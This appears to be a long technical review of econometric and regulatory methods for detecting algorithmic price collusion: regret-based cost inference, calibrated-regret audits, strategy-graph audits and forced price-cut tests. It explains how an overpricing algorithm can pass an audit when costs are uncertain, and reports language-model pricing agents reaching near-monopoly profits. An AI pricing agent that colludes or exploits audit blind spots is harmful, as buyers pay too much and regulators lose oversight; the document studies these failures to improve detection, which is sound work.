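A pricing algorithm's payoff is easier to guess than a language model's, because the seller who runs it almost certainly wants profit. The profit on each unit is the price minus the cost, and an observer can often see the prices and estimate how many units would sell at each. Only the cost is hidden, just as only η was hidden in the entry game. If the observer assumes that the algorithm learns well, they can work out which costs would justify its prices. To test that assumption instead, they can limit the cost to a plausible range and check whether any cost in it would justify the prices.

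### Two kinds of regret

Both approaches rely on regret, which is the average payoff an agent would have gained by choosing differently, with everyone else's choices unchanged. *Best-in-hindsight regret* compares the agent's payoff with what it would have earned by taking the single best action in every round. *Calibrated regret*, which computer scientists also call swap regret, is the most the agent could have gained by replacing some of its actions wherever they occurred, such as charging 6 every time it charged 8 and leaving its other prices alone.

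Suppose a seller pays 2 for each unit, and half of all days are busy:

| | Price 4 | Price 6 | Price 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet day: units sold** | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Quiet day: profit** | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| **Busy day: units sold** | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| **Busy day: profit** | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The seller charges 4 on quiet days and 8 on busy days, for an average profit of 25. The best fixed price, 6, would have averaged 24, so the seller's best-in-hindsight regret is −1. But charging 6 instead of 8 would have raised its profit on busy days from 30 to 40, so its calibrated regret is 5 a day. Only calibrated regret shows that the seller used its knowledge of which days were busy to charge too much.

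An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes several simple algorithms that achieve this. One gives each action a weight and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by a factor that is larger when that action's payoff would have been higher. It must choose randomly because an opponent who could predict its next action could make that action the wrong one every time. A seller usually sees only what it sold at the price it charged, so its algorithm must also try other prices occasionally.

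No regret is a property of a record of choices, and many different decision rules produce it. An observer who assumes no regret therefore assumes much less than one who assumes Nash play.

### What play without regret looks like

Hartline explains the connection to equilibrium by imagining a mediator who picks a past round at random and privately tells each player what it did in that round. If the players have no calibrated regret, the record is a *correlated equilibrium*, meaning that each player, on hearing its action, would be happy to repeat it. If they have no best-in-hindsight regret, the record is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, meaning that each player would rather agree in advance to follow the mediator than commit to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

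Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and a tie pays both players −6. Suppose the players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. Each averages 0 and no fixed move would do better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But each player loses whenever it chooses paper, because its opponent chooses scissors. Choosing rock in those rounds would turn each loss into a win, a gain of 2 in half the rounds, so calibrated regret averages 1 a round.

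If the players instead take turns best-responding to each other's current move, they cycle through the six combinations that aren't ties. The resulting distribution of play is a correlated equilibrium. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move equally often, so an observer who expected it would expect ties a third of the time, but none occur. The cycle also never ends, so an observer can't wait for the players' behaviour to stabilise before drawing conclusions.

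### From bids to values

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) uses the no-regret assumption to estimate how much a click is worth to advertisers. Advertisers bid for places beside search results and pay only when someone clicks. The observer knows the auction's rules and everyone's bids, and so can calculate how many clicks any other bid would have brought and at what price. The only unknown is how much a click is worth to the advertiser.

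Suppose an advertiser's bids bring 10 clicks a day for $20. A higher bid would have brought 15 clicks for $40, and a lower one 6 clicks for $10. If a click is worth v dollars, the advertiser earned 10v − 20, and would have earned 15v − 40 or 6v − 10 with the other bids. The advertiser has no regret if v is between $2.50 and $4. If a click were worth less, the advertiser should have bid lower, and if it were worth more, higher. Allowing a regret of $2 a day widens the range to between $2 and $4.40.

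Each alternative bid puts a straight-line limit on the combinations of value and regret that fit the record. Together these limits form a convex set, which is easy to compute. Sometimes no value gives zero regret. For example, if the 15 clicks had cost only $30, the lowest possible regret would be $1.11 a day, at a value of about $2.22. Nekipelov and colleagues use as their estimate a point in the set where regret is lowest relative to the value of a click.

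This method works even if advertisers have incorrect beliefs about their rivals or are still adjusting their bids. It also loses little precision, because its estimates converge almost as fast as those that assume a static Nash equilibrium.

In data from Microsoft's ad auctions, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated values. Some of each advertiser's listings had almost no regret, as equilibrium would imply, but a large share had regret well above zero. They interpret this as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid. Carelessness, or a payoff other than a fixed value per click, would produce the same pattern. Collusion could also be mistaken for low values. If advertisers agreed to keep their bids low, each could gain by breaking the agreement, but the estimation would remove most of that regret by assigning them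 lower values.

### From prices to costs

Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extend this approach to games in general, including those where a player's costs change between rounds and only that player sees them. They assume that, across all the rounds in which a seller had a given cost, no fixed price would have earned it more than the prices it chose. They prove that this condition holds in the long run exactly when the record of prices and costs approaches the set of *Bayes coarse correlated equilibria*. These are coarse correlated equilibria in which each player knows its own cost before deciding whether to follow the mediator.

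The record approaches a set of equilibria and may keep moving within that set forever. Many cost distributions can therefore fit the same prices, so the method gives a range of possible costs.

Lomys and Magnolfi tested the method on two simulated sellers whose costs had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Both sellers used regret matching, an algorithm that makes a price more likely the more the seller would have gained by always charging it. With four million rounds, the method put the mean between 2.83 and 3.15 and the standard deviation between 0.83 and 1.61. With 500,000 rounds, the upper limit on the standard deviation was 9.30.

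These ranges are wide because they allow for the slowest learning the theory permits. The simulated sellers' actual regret was about a tenth of the worst-case average, and using that lower figure gave tight estimates from only 100,000 rounds. A real observer can't measure the regret directly without knowing the costs, so they would have to justify a lower figure through simulations or knowledge of the market.

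Lomys and Magnolfi then studied Swappa, an American marketplace where independent sellers offer used phones. Over six months in 2023, they collected 259,102 daily observations from 4,980 sellers. They estimated costs for the two largest sellers, which they thought most likely to use pricing algorithms. To combine data from different phone models, they measured each price and cost relative to what Decluttr, a company that buys and resells phones itself, was charging for the same model.

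The two Swappa sellers' average costs were $56 to $91 below Decluttr's prices. Their average markups (price minus cost) were $21 to $51 on phones that sold for about $506. Lomys and Magnolfi compared these with markups at Gazelle, another company that buys and resells phones. They estimated Gazelle's costs by taking the price it publishes for buying each model and adding 10% to 30% for shipping and repairs. On one version of the iPhone 13, Gazelle's markup was $82 to $136, while the Swappa sellers' were $29 to $69. On an iPhone 11, Gazelle's range of $58 to $83 overlapped with one Swappa seller's range of $52 to $76, so the comparison is less clear for older phones.

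The Swappa estimates assume that the sellers had no regret, which Lomys and Magnolfi did not test. If the sellers were charging more than competition would justify, the method would tend to attribute the high prices to high costs and understate the markups. Lomys and Magnolfi recommend the method mainly for markets with many independent sellers, where collusion is less of a concern. Swappa is such a market, unlike one dominated by two algorithms.

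### Checking the estimates against known payoffs

Researchers can rarely check such estimates against the true payoffs, except in experiments, where they set the payoffs themselves. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2018), Nisan and Noti took records of people playing games in such experiments, hid one payoff at a time and tried to recover it.

In one example, Up gave Row a hidden payoff x if Column played Left and 0 if Column played Right. Down gave Row 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Over 200 rounds, Column played Left 68% of the time and Row played Up 11% of the time. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, Row would be indifferent between Up and Down, so 0.68x would equal 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32. This gives an estimate of 13.7 for x, but its true value was 10.

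At the true payoff of x = 10, Up averaged 6.8 and Down averaged 9.32, so Row should never have played Up. Assuming Nash play led to an estimated payoff that made Row's mistakes look reasonable. Choosing the value with the lowest regret had the same effect, because in games of this size it always gives the same answer as assuming Nash play, apart from rounding. Nisan and Noti's whole-number version gave x = 13, where Row's regret would have been 0.12 a round, compared with 0.33 at the true value.

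Nisan and Noti suggest a method that allows for mistakes. It averages all the possible values of x, giving less weight to those that imply more regret. In this example, regret rises by only 0.07 for each unit that x falls below 13.7, but by 0.61 for each unit above it. Low values therefore get more weight than high ones, and the average came out at 10.2. They call this method quantal regret and compared it with the others on two sets of experiments:

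| Average error | Nash play | Lowest regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action games (108 sessions) | 2.99 | 2.84 | 2.04 |
| Ad auctions, VCG rules | 5.38 | 5.13 | 3.42 |
| Ad auctions, second-price rules | 7.74 or 8.02 | 6.32 | 3.85 |

Theorists favour the VCG auction design, while search engines commonly use generalised second-price rules. For generalised second-price auctions, Nisan and Noti tried two methods based on Nash play, and both had about twice the average error of quantal regret. Allowing for mistakes reduced the error much more than replacing Nash play with lowest regret, which in most cases helped only slightly.

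The players in these experiments were people, and a good learning algorithm might have less regret. Some evidence also comes from real auctions. Hartline reports that Noti and Syrgkanis predicted bids in online ad auctions with a regret-based method, and that it beat standard methods when circumstances such as supply changed.

### Testing for regret instead of assuming it

A regulator who suspects an algorithm of overcharging can't assume that it has no regret. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) therefore test for low regret instead of assuming it to infer costs. The regulator sets a range of possible costs, and the seller passes if its calibrated regret is low for at least one of them. They call such a seller plausibly non-collusive.

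The test was designed with American law in mind. Courts there generally require evidence of an explicit agreement before they hold firms liable for collusion, but pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices without one. The test uses the seller's own records and doesn't require its source code or its rivals' prices. It also doesn't penalise sellers, such as hotels that all charge more on busy weekdays, for responding to the same information.

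Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, give a further reason for using calibrated regret. A rival can manipulate an algorithm that minimises only best-in-hindsight regret. The weakness is visible in a payoff table from Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*:

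| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| **State 2** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the market is in state 1 for 50 rounds and then in state 2 for 50. An algorithm that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far plays action 1 throughout state 1 and earns 25. In state 2, action 1 loses 1 a round, but the algorithm keeps playing it for 25 rounds because its total is still the highest. It then switches to action 3, because action 2's total still includes its losses from state 1. The algorithm ends with a total of 0.

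No fixed action would have earned more than 0, so the algorithm has no best-in-hindsight regret. But had it played action 2 instead of action 3 in the last 25 rounds, it would have earned 25 more, so its calibrated regret is 0.25 a round. A rival who understands this slow reaction can exploit it. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller leads another into charging high prices in a large share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has best-in-hindsight regret in the long run.

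Low calibrated regret for both sellers would rule out collusion, because their play would then approach a correlated equilibrium. Testing only one seller isn't enough, because the best response to a rival's high price may also be a high price.

### How the audit works

For each round, the regulator needs the price, the share of buyers who bought, and the algorithm's probability of choosing each possible price. The 2025 version of the audit has four steps.

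1. *Estimate the demand at every price.* If the algorithm chose a price with probability 0.2 and 30% of buyers bought, the regulator records a demand of 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 at that price and 0 at the other prices it might have chosen. These figures make no sense for a single round, but their average over many rounds approaches the true demand. If the algorithm never uses a price, the regulator assumes that it would sell as much as the next lower price in use, or to everyone if there is none. This is the most it could sell, because demand doesn't rise with price.
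2. *Calculate the calibrated regret for a given cost.* For each price the seller used, the regulator finds the replacement that would have added the most profit, then adds up these gains.
3. *Find the cost in the allowed range that gives the lowest regret.* The seller gets the benefit of the doubt about its cost.
4. *Add a margin for statistical error and compare the total with a threshold.* The seller passes if the total is no higher.

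The 2024 version required the algorithm to use every price at least occasionally. The new treatment of unused prices removes this requirement, but a seller that does not use a price must accept the most unfavourable assumption about what it would have sold at that price.

The seller with quiet and busy days shows how the third step works. At its true cost of 2, its calibrated regret was 5. A higher assumed cost makes charging 8 on busy days look more reasonable, because the lost sales matter less. But above 3.5, charging only 4 on quiet days looks like a mistake. The lowest regret is 1.25, at a cost of 3.5, so a threshold of 1 would still catch this seller. If every day were busy, a cost of 4 would fully justify charging 8, and the seller would pass. An algorithm that varies its prices is therefore harder to excuse than one that always charges the same price.

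A seller can also pass the audit by ignoring what it knows. If this seller charged 6 every day, it would have no regret of either kind, even though it would earn more by charging 4 on quiet days. The audit can detect unused information only if the seller's prices show that it has the information.

### What a failed audit shows

A seller can fail the test without colluding, because a badly designed algorithm also has regret. Hartline and colleagues accept this because, they argue, good algorithms are easy to get and a seller has no sound business reason to use a bad one.

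A seller that accounts for repeated play can also fail the audit. Suppose two sellers keep their prices high because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Their strategies may be best responses to each other over the long run, and so form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The audit compares profits within each round and treats the rival's prices as fixed, so it counts their failure to cut prices as regret. A regulator may want to stop this behaviour, but a failed audit doesn't show whether the sellers are pursuing a joint payoff, avoiding a price war or making mistakes.

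The audit also evaluates one record, not the algorithm that produced it. Suppose a seller's algorithm secretly tosses a coin before the first round, then colludes forever on heads and competes forever on tails. After tails, its record looks just like that of an algorithm that always competes. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method based on the record alone can reliably measure the algorithm's average regret over both outcomes. Their proof does not cover audits that query a frozen copy of the algorithm.

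### An overpricing algorithm that passes

Hartline and colleagues use a simulation to show that the generous treatment of costs creates a more serious problem. Two sellers had costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and could charge any of 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95. Each buyer valued each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and bought the one with the larger difference between value and price, or neither if each price exceeded the product's value to the buyer.

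Both sellers used a simple form of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each price's payoff. It charged the price with the highest estimate most of the time and tried a random price in 1% of rounds. It had no memory of its rival's prices, so it couldn't learn to punish price cuts. But it estimated payoffs as if they were stable, when they actually changed as the rival learned. The resulting errors led it to charge too much.

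Hartline and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for a million rounds each. In most runs the sellers ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65 and earning 0.169 and 0.122 a round. In the equilibrium with the highest profits, they would charge 0.50 and 0.55 and earn 0.159 and 0.114. Hartline and colleagues' 2024 paper gave 0.60 and 0.66 as the collusive prices for the same market, so the algorithms reached almost exactly those prices, although maximizing their joint payoff was not their objective.

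They then audited seller 1. Its estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator who knew the true cost would fail the seller, but one who thought the cost could be 0.3 would pass it.

The reason is clear from seller 1's options when its rival charges 0.65:

| Seller 1's price | Share of buyers | Profit if cost is 0.1 | Profit if cost is 0.3 |
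|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.439 | 0.1755 | 0.0878 |
| 0.55 | 0.389 | 0.1749 | 0.0972 |
| 0.60 | 0.339 | 0.1694 | 0.1016 |
| 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.1588 | 0.1011 |

At its true cost, seller 1 would do best to charge 0.50. Its actual price of 0.60 would be the best choice at a cost of 0.3, or at any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31. Seller 2's price of 0.65 is the best response to 0.60 if its cost is between about 0.32 and 0.41. Sellers with costs of 0.25 and 0.35 would therefore be in a Nash equilibrium at these prices.

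In the example, an economist who assumes no regret would also underestimate seller 1's markup. From the seller's price of 0.60, the economist would infer a cost between 0.21 and 0.31 and a markup between 0.29 and 0.39, but the true markup is 0.50.

Overpricing is hard to detect even when the regulator knows the cost. Seller 1 charged 20% above the equilibrium price, but given its rival's price, this reduced its profit by only 0.006, or about 3.5%. Profit changes slowly near its maximum, so a large price increase can produce little regret. The threshold therefore has to be low, which requires a lot of data.

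The simulation had far too little data for the audit's formal guarantee. Its algorithms used their rarest prices about once in 1,900 rounds. At a 95% confidence level, the error margin in the fourth step would be about 150 after a million rounds, although regret can't exceed 0.95 in this market. With a margin that large, even an honest seller would fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues could use the 0.006 threshold only because they applied it to the estimates without the margin. To guarantee a correct result with that threshold, the regulator would need hundreds of trillions of rounds.

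The formula covers the worst case, so the estimates may be reliable much sooner. It requires fewer rounds when the seller uses fewer prices or experiments more. About 17 million rounds would be enough for a seller that uses each of five prices at least 10% of the time, with a regret target of 5% of the highest price. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales.

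### Finding out the cost

Hartline and colleagues propose looking outside the pricing data for evidence about costs. American competition law forbids some practices outright and judges others in context, under the rule of reason. The researchers designed the audit to work as an outright rule, but suggest that regulators use the rule of reason to decide which costs are realistic for a market.

The evidence about the seller's cost has to be fairly precise. In the simulation, the estimated regret was 0.012 at a cost of 0.1 and 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. Estimated regret is a convex function of cost, so between those two points it can't be above the straight line joining them, which falls to 0.006 at a cost of about 0.23. A regulator who allows for costs that high will pass the seller. The regulator can therefore catch a seller whose true cost is 0.1 only if the upper limit on cost is below 0.23.

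The regulator can't narrow the range by applying Lomys and Magnolfi's method to the seller's prices, because that method assumes what the audit is testing. A better approach is the one they used to estimate Gazelle's costs. They added an allowance for shipping and repairs to the prices the company published for buying phones, so the estimate didn't depend on how Gazelle chose its selling prices.

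Another option is to record the cost that each seller enters when it sets up a pricing algorithm. Hartline and colleagues suggested in 2024 that platforms that supply these algorithms could hold sellers to the costs they report. This would have caught the simulated seller, whose algorithm had the correct cost of 0.1, but not a seller who entered 0.3 to get higher prices. Hartline and colleagues treat that second case as a separate problem because the seller, not the algorithm, causes the overpricing, although buyers pay too much in both cases.

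In the 2026 review, Hartline still lists unknown costs as a reason the audit can miss overpricing. In their 2026 paper, Hartline and colleagues examine a different approach, stopping algorithms from exchanging information. California and New York passed laws on algorithmic pricing in 2025, and a bill in Congress would go further in restricting communication between algorithms. Hartline and colleagues argue that such broad restrictions would also forbid algorithms that compete properly.

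The two-state table shows why. An algorithm with no calibrated regret must detect the change to state 2 and play action 2 for at least 25 rounds, and it earns at least 25 in total, more than any fixed action could. Its choices therefore carry useful information about the state, which in a market includes what its rivals are doing. Hartline and colleagues prove that in some games an algorithm with no calibrated regret cannot avoid this when it plays against any of a broad class of common learning algorithms. They concede that these worst-case games may not be typical of real markets. Instead of a ban, they favour tests on data from deployed algorithms, legal protection for algorithms that pass, and closer scrutiny of suppliers that serve several competitors or pool their private data.

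## Frozen pricing policies and the responses that prices never show

The regret audit can't show whether a seller keeps its price high for fear of retaliation, because it works from the prices that sellers actually charged. If nobody ever undercuts, the record contains no retaliation. Game theorists call the situations that arise in actual play *on-path* and all others *off-path*. A threat that deters undercutting stays off-path because the seller never has to carry it out.

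Whether there is a threat also affects what counts as collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) contrasts two uses of the word. The economist Joseph Harrington reserves it for firms that reward each other for keeping prices high and punish each other for failing to. Many computer scientists apply it to any prices above the competitive level.

An auditor with access to the algorithm doesn't have to wait for someone to undercut. The auditor can freeze the policy, so that it stops learning, and ask what price it would charge after any history. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, develop an audit of this kind. Their smallest example has two sellers with a unit cost of 1 and three possible prices: the one-period Nash price (about 1.47), the monopoly price (about 1.92) and the midpoint. Their demand formula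 gives a seller these profits per period:

| | Rival low | Rival middle | Rival high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0.223 | 0.310 | 0.368 |
| **Middle** | 0.185 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| **High** | 0.118 | 0.220 | 0.337 |

A seller that cared only about the current period would answer high with middle, and middle or low with low.

Now suppose both sellers charge the high price in every recorded period, and each remembers only last period's prices. Both could be following any of these policies:

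- *Unconditional:* always charge high.
- *Punish and return:* charge high if both sellers charged high or both charged low last period, and low otherwise.
- *Grim trigger:* charge high if both charged high last period, and low otherwise.

If one seller cuts to the middle price for a period, it earns 0.410 instead of 0.337. An unconditional rival doesn't respond, so the seller could keep undercutting forever. Under punish and return, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then go back to the high price. The cut gains about 0.07 now and loses about 0.11 a period later, so it is unprofitable if the seller values next period's profit at more than 63% of this period's. Grim trigger punishes forever, which lowers that threshold to 39%. Only the last two policies would punish a cut, but all three produce the same price record if neither seller makes one. *Learning to Charge More*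 (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning, the trial-and-error algorithm described earlier, ends up with the unconditional policy or grim trigger.

### Drawing a policy as a graph

To build what Eschenbaum and Meylahn call a strategy graph, the auditor asks both frozen policies what they would charge after each of the nine possible price pairs. An arrow leads from each pair to the pair that would follow it. From any starting point, the arrows eventually lead into a loop, the *attractor*, which may be a single pair that repeats. If the graph has several unconnected parts, the measures use the largest. The main ones are:

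- *Maximum betweenness.* For each pair outside the attractor, count how many pairs pass through it on their way to the attractor, including itself. The measure is the highest count.
- *Attractor in-degree.* This is the number of arrows that lead directly into the attractor, including its own. If the attractor has several pairs, the measure is their average.
- *Average path length.* This is the average number of steps needed to reach the attractor.

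In one competitive equilibrium, both sellers charge low whatever happened before, so all nine arrows lead to (low, low). Under punish and return, seven pairs lead to (low, low), which leads to (high, high). Those seven and (low, low) itself give a maximum betweenness of 8:

| Measure | Always low | Punish and return |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 |
| Attractor in-degree | 9 | 2 |
| Average path length | 0.89 | 1.67 |

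These calculations don't use demand, costs or how high the prices are. A seller therefore can't pass by claiming a high cost, but two sellers that always charge high prices have the same graph as two that always charge low prices, except for the price pair at its centre. The measures test for punishment, so the auditor has to check separately whether prices are high.

### Equilibria that the measures misread

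Eschenbaum and Meylahn calculated the measures for all 101 Nash equilibria that arise in this game as the sellers' patience varies. They compared them with a collusion index, which is 0 when sellers earn the one-period Nash profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit:

| Price at the main attractor | Equilibria | Collusion index | Maximum betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 48 | 0.70 | 3 to 8 |
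| High | 25 | 1 | 5 to 8 |

Maximum betweenness separates the first group perfectly, but 27 of that group's 28 equilibria contain a grim trigger. Under the grim trigger described above, (high, high) leads only to itself, and no other pair leads to it. The other eight pairs form the largest part of the graph and all lead directly to (low, low), so the measures indicate competition even though sellers that start at the high price would stay there forever.

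Using the part of the graph with the highest price doesn't solve the problem. The correlation between maximum betweenness and the index then falls from 0.94 to 0.02, because no punishment path leads back to the isolated pair. A better check is to start from the prices the sellers currently charge, change one of them and follow the arrows. For example, cutting one price from (high, high) would send grim-trigger sellers to (low, low) permanently.

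The measures can also make competitive sellers look collusive. Suppose two sellers ignore the future and each best-responds to the price its rival charged last period. They reach (low, low) within two steps from any starting prices and stay there. But their graph has a maximum betweenness of 3, an in-degree of 4 and an average path length of 1.44, all within the ranges for equilibria at the middle price. This pair is not among the 101 equilibria because each seller wrongly expects the other to repeat its last price. A real pricing algorithm might well work this way, though.

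A single response can mislead an auditor in the same way. If a rival cuts its price from high to middle, this short-sighted seller charges low in the next period, just as a punisher would. But only the punisher charges high while its rival does and goes back to high after the punishment.

### Policies that algorithms learned

Eschenbaum and Meylahn then tested the measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning policies. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period, which gives 225 states. Each pair trained for a million periods. They varied how much weight the algorithms gave to future profit, because those that gave it the most weight never learned to compete and would have left no competitive policies for comparison.

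Across all the pairs, the collusion index correlated at +0.67 with maximum betweenness, −0.67 with attractor in-degree and +0.57 with average path length. The correlation with maximum betweenness was 0.06 among the least patient pairs and 0.73 among the most patient. In the most patient group, half the pairs with an index above 0.8 had a maximum betweenness of at least 223 of a possible 224, so in that half nearly every route back to the attractor passed through a single state.

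The researchers also paired policies that had not trained together. Learned policies adapt closely to their training partner, so collusion broke down, and the average index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Maximum betweenness had a correlation of 0.69 with the index when 500 of these rematched pairs were pooled with 500 original pairs, but only 0.06 among the rematched pairs alone. Their average maximum betweenness was 89, so much of the structure from collusion remained after the collusion ended. In-degree was a better indicator, with a correlation of −0.46.

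With a correlation of 0.67, maximum betweenness accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index, so it is a weak guide to any one pair. If both followed bell curves, a pair whose betweenness was one standard deviation above average would still have a below-average index about 18% of the time. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff and state that the screen "is not a finding of collusion". They note that a bottleneck may come from an operational constraint, or from an arbitrary response in a state the algorithm rarely visited in training.

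The index also measures profit, not threats, so a correlation with it doesn't establish that the measures detect threats in learned policies. A strategy graph describes a pair of agents, so an auditor can query one agent on its own but can't draw the graph's arrows without the rival's policy. As the rematching showed, the same policy can lead to collusion with one rival and competition with another.

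### Forcing a price cut

A more direct test is to make one seller cut its price and see how the other responds. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) used this test to distinguish "genuine" collusion, which relies on punishment, from "spurious" collusion, in which algorithms fail to discover that undercutting is profitable.

One study compared two ways for Q-learning algorithms to explore. In the first, the algorithm tries prices at random, less and less often as it learns. In the second, it starts with unrealistically high estimates of what every price will earn. It always charges the price with the highest estimate, and when that price earns less than estimated, it lowers the estimate and moves on to another price.

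Some of the algorithms had no memory of past prices, so they could not have punished a rival for cutting its price. These algorithms ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest available price above their cost of 1, when they explored randomly, but far more when they used optimistic estimates. Results were similar for algorithms that had a memory but gave almost no weight to the future. When the researchers forced a price cut, rivals punished it only if the high prices had come from random exploration by patient algorithms.

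In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) ran a similar test on algorithms that use neural networks. After training, Frick froze the policies and forced one seller to charge its best one-period response for a single period. The price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In the rest it raised profit, but usually by no more than 1%. Some of these sellers were just charging high prices unconditionally.

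An unprofitable price cut doesn't prove that the rival is threatening to retaliate, either. Early in training, when prices were close to the competitive level, cuts were unprofitable in about 41% of tests. At a competitive price, a seller has nothing to gain by deviating, whether or not its rival would retaliate. The auditor therefore needs to look at the starting price and the rival's reaction as well as the deviator's profit. High profit is also weak evidence of punishment. Frick found a correlation of only 0.20 between profit and passing the test, and cites 0.12 for earlier Q-learning experiments.

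Language models sometimes undercut each other without being forced to. Lee (2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*) put small models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers. When Google's Gemini ran all four, the sellers captured 72% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. In mixed markets, Gemini opened at the highest price, but once prices had settled, it lowered its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. If its rivals kept their prices high, the threat of retaliation from Gemini is unlikely to be the main reason.

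An auditor couldn't draw a full strategy graph for these models. Each model received the last 20 rounds of prices from four sellers, which would allow about 10⁹⁴ histories even with only 15 possible prices. The auditor could instead take a saved history, change one price in it and query the model many times. Each model also wrote a short plan and a lesson for itself every round, so the auditor would have to decide whether to keep those notes or let the model rewrite them after the change.

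### How a wrong demand model raises prices

Chica and colleagues show how high prices can arise when an algorithm never tries undercutting. Suppose two Q-learning sellers start with an estimated value of zero for every price, and both happen to pick the high price throughout their exploration period. Its estimated value rises while the others stay at zero, so both sellers keep charging it once exploration ends. The minimum probability they prove for this is below 1 in 50,000 with two sellers and 15 prices, so the proof establishes that it can happen but not how often. Sellers can also end up charging the competitive price indefinitely in the same way.

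Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, describe a mistake that doesn't depend on such an unlikely run of choices. In one of their examples, two sellers have no costs, and each sells

1 − (own price) + ½ × (rival's price)

If each best-responds to the other, both charge 2/3 and earn 0.44. Together they would earn the most if both charged 1, which would give each 0.50.

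But these sellers don't take their rival into account. Each fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, then charges the price that would earn the most if that line were correct. Both start with a period of random experiments, independent of each other, and afterwards update their line every period. The slope of the fitted line is

−1 + ½ × (covariance of the two prices ÷ variance of own price)

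The true effect of a seller's own price on its sales is −1. If its price and its rival's have varied independently, their covariance is zero and the seller estimates this effect correctly. If the prices have risen and fallen together, the rival's price increases have boosted the seller's sales whenever it raised its own price. The resulting omitted-variable bias makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are.

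In the extreme case, the two sellers have always charged the same price as each other, 0.5 on some days and 0.6 on others. Each sold 0.75 at the lower price and 0.70 at the higher one. Each seller concludes that raising its price by 0.1 reduces its sales by 0.05, but if only one had raised its price, its sales would have fallen by 0.10. The line each seller fits to its sales is 1 − ½ × price, and the most profitable price on that line is 1, the monopoly price.

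The sellers' first experiments were independent, so something else must make their prices move together. Suppose both experimented around 0.5. At first each estimates the correct slope and charges 0.625, the best response to a rival at 0.5. Both records now contain lower prices early on and higher prices later, so the prices have a positive covariance. This flattens the fitted lines, which pushes prices up and adds to the covariance. Baek and colleagues prove that this process sustains itself. If the initial experiments are small and the process runs long enough, both prices approach 1. If both sellers experiment around the same price between 2/3 and 1, they end up close to where they started.

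Nothing in the sellers' data then reveals the mistake, because when both charge 1, each sells 0.5, as its line predicts. If one seller cut its price to 0.75 while the rival stayed at 1, its profit would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, but its line predicts a fall to 0.47. Each seller correctly predicts its sales at the current prices but is wrong about what would happen if it changed its own price. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

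Freezing such a seller would show that it charges the same price whatever its rival does, and so makes no threat. But it would also hide a slower response. If the rival kept undercutting, the seller's sales at its high price would fall, its fitted line would become steeper, and it would eventually charge less. An auditor can observe this response only by leaving learning on.

Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 rental homes in Boston, using more realistic demand and observed rents as the competitive benchmark. Rents ended above the benchmark from most starting points, especially when landlords began by trying similar rents well above or below it. The researchers assumed that actual rents were competitive, so the simulation shows what this pricing method could do in such a market, not what landlords have done.

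The mistake persists only if sellers experiment too little. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) proves that sellers who ignore their rivals still reach the competitive price if they keep varying their own prices at random. If the variation fades too quickly, prices can settle anywhere in a continuous range. It also finds that a seller who takes rivals' prices into account earns more than one who doesn't, so sellers have a reason to correct the mistake. An auditor could test for this mistake by adding independent random changes to each seller's price while the sellers are still learning. If a wrong demand model is keeping prices high, prices should drift down towards the competitive level.

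### High prices with neither threats nor mistakes

Sellers can even keep prices high without making threats or overlooking a better strategy. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), one seller commits to a no-regret learning algorithm, and the other then chooses its pricing policy. The second seller does well by drawing its prices from a fixed distribution, without reacting to the first seller.

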